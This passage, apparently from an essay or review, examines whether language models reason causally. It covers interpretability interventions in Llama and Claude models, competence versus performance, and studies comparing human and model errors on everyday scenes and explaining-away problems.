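Philosophers faced the same problem long before. If any mapping from physical states to computational ones counts, a physical system can be said to carry out computations that have nothing to do with how it works. One reply is to restrict which mappings count. In the experiment with names, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the network was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed its ability to do the task. But some networks seem to store information in non-linear forms, which a linear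 mapping would miss. Sutter, Minder and their co-authors see no principled way to choose between a simple mapping and an accurate one. They note that researchers never settled the same trade-off for probes, despite arguing over it.

Another reply is to require that the mapping work on inputs that differ from those used to find it. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained new names. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Requiring the mapping to generalise is a strong reply to the theorem, which guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample and use it on new cases.

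Neither safeguard is enough alone. Sutter and colleagues (2026) showed that even a linear mapping can create a variable that the network doesn't use. They tested an absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). A language model tracks the subject's gender to choose pronouns, and a separate state controls the verb. The mapping connected the two, so copying the "gender" of another sentence changed the verb. This also worked on test sentences that the search had not used.

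A more plausible variable had the same fault. People adding 27 and 64 carry a 1 from the units to the tens. The researchers looked for this carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found a state that seemed to hold it. Replacing that state with one from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps usually worked. But when the researchers deleted the state, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The swaps show that the state *can* control the answer, but the deletion suggests that the model hardly relies on it. This isn't conclusive, because other parts of the network may have made up for the loss.

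Checking where ordinary inputs lie also supports this. With a genuine variable, the activations from ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs. In the sums, the swap changed the answer only after it pushed the activations outside the region where ordinary inputs lie. Researchers who report a high score should therefore also delete the state and check where ordinary inputs fall.

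### Intermediate steps in production models

Tracing studies try to follow a computation through the network without starting from a proposed algorithm. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers replace parts of the network with an approximation whose units are easier to interpret, and trace which units influence which. They then alter the corresponding activations in the original network to check the result.

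When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units for Texas before answering "Austin". Replacing them with units for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The answer thus depended on an intermediate step that the prompt didn't mention. The model also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both a step of reasoning and something like recall contributed to the answer.

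The study also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the 1, as schools teach. Its explanation matched what people write about addition rather than the computation the study traced, which is a reason to be careful with models' accounts of their own causal reasoning.

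The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Singh and colleagues add that nobody knows the true variables inside a modern language model, so an interpretable replacement is hard to check. This is the main reason they study Othello-GPT instead.

### A causal account of a network and a causal model of the world

All these experiments use causal methods to explain a network, but that doesn't show that the network understands causes. The Texas units help cause the model's answer, but they don't represent a cause in the world, because Dallas does not cause Austin to be a capital.

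In the drug example, suppose a network has learned only the survival rates in the hospital's records. Researchers find the internal state that represents "took the drug". Whenever they copy that state from the network's run on a treated patient into its run on an untreated one, the prediction rises to the rate for treated patients. The interchange accuracy is 100%, and the researchers have a correct causal account of the network. But the swap is a rung-2 experiment on the network, not on the patients, and the network has still learned only a correlation, which gives the wrong answer about what would happen if everyone were treated.

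To find a causal model of the world inside a network, researchers would need to locate the network's representation of a mechanism and change it. The Othello edits changed the network's representation of where the discs were, and the network then applied its usual rules. Butkus and Kriegeskorte came closer when they altered a small transformer's representation of an arrow in a causal graph and the transformer's answers changed to match.

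A similar experiment on a language model could use the two versions of the firing-squad story, in which soldier B follows either the captain or soldier A. Researchers would look for the internal state that represents what makes B fire, and copy it from the model's run on the second version into its run on the first. The answers to the intervention and counterfactual questions should then change, while the answer to the rung-1 question should stay the same.

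## What do comparisons with people show?

People make many of the mistakes that critics hold against language models, so those mistakes don't prove that a causal model is missing. People can reason about causes, so failing a question that they often get wrong is weak evidence that a solver can't. For example, say people miss a question 30% of the time and a system that only matches patterns misses it 40% of the time. If a solver is initially 50% likely to be matching patterns rather than reasoning as people do, a miss raises that probability to only 57%.

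*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. This criticism is fair only for tasks on which people do badly. People did far better than the best model on the counterfactual questions in METER, by Li and colleagues, so an inflated picture of human competence doesn't explain that gap.

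### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish what a system is able to do (competence) from what it does on a given occasion (performance). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly because of nerves despite knowing the subject.

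Psychologists look for competence that poor performance may hide. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so they do expect things to fall, and their clumsiness hides this. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked an ability than a failure to speak English would have been.

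Language models face obstacles of their own. Millière and Rathkopf describe a grammar experiment in which asking models which of two sentences was better English often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Another obstacle is too little computation before the answer, which may be why GPT-5.5 did worse on CLadder without reasoning. Mechanisms inside a model can also interfere with each other. Small transformers trained on a kind of clock arithmetic developed a general method while memorised answers still spoiled their output. Their scores improved once further training removed those answers.

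*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. This works better for grammar than for causation. A model may give "the prisoner would still be dead" a high probability because similar sentences are common, so the probability is no easier to interpret than a typed answer.

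Appeals to hidden competence can also make a claim untestable. If its defenders think a language model is equally likely to fail whether or not it has a causal model, the likelihood ratio is 1 and failure is no evidence against the claim. Millière and Rathkopf propose accepting an excuse only if the obstacle really lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Testers can check the first condition by removing the obstacle. The second rules out some excuses in advance. Long multiplication is separate from knowing which variable to adjust for, so testers can fairly give the model a calculator. But when GPT-4o extracted the right causal graph from a story and then gave answers that contradicted it, it failed at part of causal reasoning itself.

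### Soup, stew and a stove

The psychologists Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan compared people and models on everyday scenes in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, first released in June 2026. In one scene, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? The official answer is colder. Another question asks the reverse. Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, so was the soup on the stove or on the table? Someone who answers both questions from one causal model should do about equally well on them. The test has 433 such two-option questions in 11 categories, about spills, movements, left and right, and compass directions.

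The 142 participants answered 55 questions each and got 71% right. They usually worked out where the soup had been, but often went wrong when asked what would happen to it. Small changes in content also affected their answers. For example, 79% said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

Among the 46 language models, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. The model whose answers best matched people's was Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, which scored only 61%. Across the 22 combinations of category and direction, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. To check whether simple word associations could explain the resemblance, Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for how improbable each text was according to GPT-2, an old model. This hardly changed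 how well the models' answers predicted people's. Richer associations, such as the one between stew and stoves, could still explain the resemblance.

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the open models' attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. Some heads affected the answer mainly when an irrelevant object changed, such as a painting to a mountain, and others mainly when the relation changed, such as north to south. Switching off the first group reduced the match with people more than switching off the second group or randomly chosen heads. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. They don't deny that either can also represent abstract causal structure, and they point out that people can step back and notice such mistakes.

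The experiment is good evidence that the same questions are hard for people and the weaker models. The claim about mechanisms is less secure, because the experiment did not disable parts of participants' brains and its conclusion about people therefore rests on analogy. In a follow-up where only the object changed between questions, heads that ignore the object could not have predicted any difference, so the content-sensitive heads were almost certain to predict better. The most accurate models, which resembled people less, could not be inspected in this way.

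Some of the human errors may be reasonable readings of the story. Storytellers rarely mention a stove for no reason, and people cook stew on stoves, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. A reader wouldn't assume this about coffee in a cup. If so, the contrast between stew and coffee comes from knowing what people do in kitchens, which is causal knowledge. A second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so guessing can't be the whole explanation, but reading the story the same way each time would also produce repeated mistakes. Adding "and leaves the stew on the table" to the story would help to show whether readers assume that Ali will heat the stew.

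The answer key also looks unreliable in places. In one published example, a box is east of Ali, who turns around, and the listed answer puts the box west of him, though it is still east. In another, Milwaukee is south of Mark, who goes west, and the listed answer puts Mark northeast of the city instead of northwest. These errors may be only in the appendix. If they were also in the key used for marking, people and models who reasoned correctly would have lost marks on the same questions and appeared to share an error. Most of the key is probably sound, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%.

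### Explaining away

Effects with two possible causes allow a more exact comparison. Suppose rain and a sprinkler can each wet the grass, and each occurs on half of all days, independently of the other. Seeing wet grass makes rain more likely. Then learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. Psychologists call this explaining away. A system that merely associated the three things would tend to treat the sprinkler as a further sign of rain.

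These are rung-1 questions, but their answers depend on the causal graph. If one cause had two effects instead, and we knew the cause was present, learning about one effect would not change the probability of the other.

The correct strength of explaining away depends on two numbers: the chance m that a cause, when present, wets the grass, and the chance b that something else does, such as dew. A common formula for combining them is

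P(wet) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ,

where n is the number of causes present. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of rain on a day when the grass is wet:

| Each cause works (m) | Something else works (b) | Rain, if the sprinkler was off | Rain, if the sprinkler was on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 80% | 20% | 81% | 54% | 27 points |
| 50% | 40% | 64% | 55% | 9 points |

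Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four language models 11 questions about such structures. For comparison they used the answers of 48 students from an earlier experiment by Rehder and Waldmann, in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*. The stories concerned weather, economics and sociology. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Besides explaining away, the questions tested whether learning about one cause changed the judged probability of the other when the effect was unknown, which it shouldn't if the causes are independent:

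| | Explaining away | One cause, given the other (effect unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strongest | Slightly less likely |
| Claude 3 Opus | Stronger than people's | Almost unchanged |
| People | Weak | More likely |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro | Reversed | Much more likely |

Newer models mostly follow the pattern of the top two rows. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, found explaining away in 27 of 30 models and settings, and OpenAI's o3 also treated the causes as perfectly independent. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models, replaced the variables' names with random strings and inserted irrelevant sentences. Most models explained away more strongly than people and treated the causes as independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed across the eight conditions, so it can't have relied on facts about cities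 or religion. These models are no longer the strongest, but they show that training on human text doesn't force a model to copy this human bias.

These results don't show that the models reason better than people, because the stories never stated how reliable the causes were and so don't determine a correct strength. In the 2026 paper, the human difference was about 10 points, close to the last row of the table, which applies to someone who thinks that causes often fail and that other things can produce the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were closer to the first row, which treats the stated causes as sufficient and nearly exhaustive. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, which a doctor, for example, would often be wrong to ignore.

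The students' failure to keep the causes independent is harder to defend, because other causes of the effect would not make these two correlated. But *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that people sometimes add causes the problem doesn't mention, and their judgements can then be consistent with a fuller causal structure. A student might assume that something about modern societies leads more people to live in cities and fewer to attend church.

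Agreement between a solver's answers is better evidence of a causal model than any single answer. Dettki fitted a small causal model with three or four adjustable numbers to the answers to ten of the questions and used it to predict the answer to the eleventh. The predictions reached an R² of up to 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.94 for people. But the fitted model assumes that causes are independent, and it fitted people's answers closely even though they violated that assumption, so a high R² does not rule out a clear violation.

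The subject matter affected the students' answers less than the four models', and had little effect on the students overall. By contrast, subject matter such as coffee and stew strongly affected Studdiford and Lupyan's participants. The students had studied unfamiliar material, passed a test on it and had a diagram of the causal graph on the screen. People can evidently reason more abstractly when the conditions encourage it, so 71% on quick questions about kitchens may not be the limit of their competence.

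### A human standard or a correct one?

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level systems, which match people's scores, from human-like ones, which also share their errors and uncertainty. In causal inference, being more accurate can conflict with being more human-like. A model that corrected its independence violations would become less like the students, just as GPT-5.2 resembled people less than Gemma did because it avoided their mistakes. A model used to simulate how readers understand a story should reproduce the human pattern, while one used to choose a treatment should give the right answer. A test for a causal world model should also score correctness, provided that the question determines a right answer.

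People's answers are still useful for checking that proviso. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement, and they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. When most people reject an official answer on a subject they know well, it is more reasonable to doubt the answer first than to doubt the people.

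A comparison also needs matched conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. In the explaining-away experiments, the students had training and a diagram to help them, but they answered with a slider that started at 50. This may have pulled their answers toward the middle and made explaining away look weaker. They also learned the causes from descriptions rather than experience, and people seem to explain away less well that way.

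Similar total scores are poor evidence of similar reasoning. Two solvers who are right 71% and 61% of the time on two-option questions will agree on about 55% of them even if their errors are unrelated, and two who are both right 95% of the time will agree on about 90%. Researchers therefore need to give people and models the same items and check whether they miss the same ones more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. Other signs of difficulty are also useful, such as the length of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning on questions that more people got wrong, although it answered most of them correctly.

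The rain and sprinkler table could be used to distinguish human-like error from correct inference. Researchers would give people and models the numbers in each row, with the same training and the same way of answering. A solver that calculates from the causal model should show explaining away that falls from 50 points to 27 and then to 9. One that imitates the usual human answers should stay near 10 points in every row. A solver that follows a fixed rule that a known cause makes the other unlikely should sharply lower the other cause's probability even in the last row.
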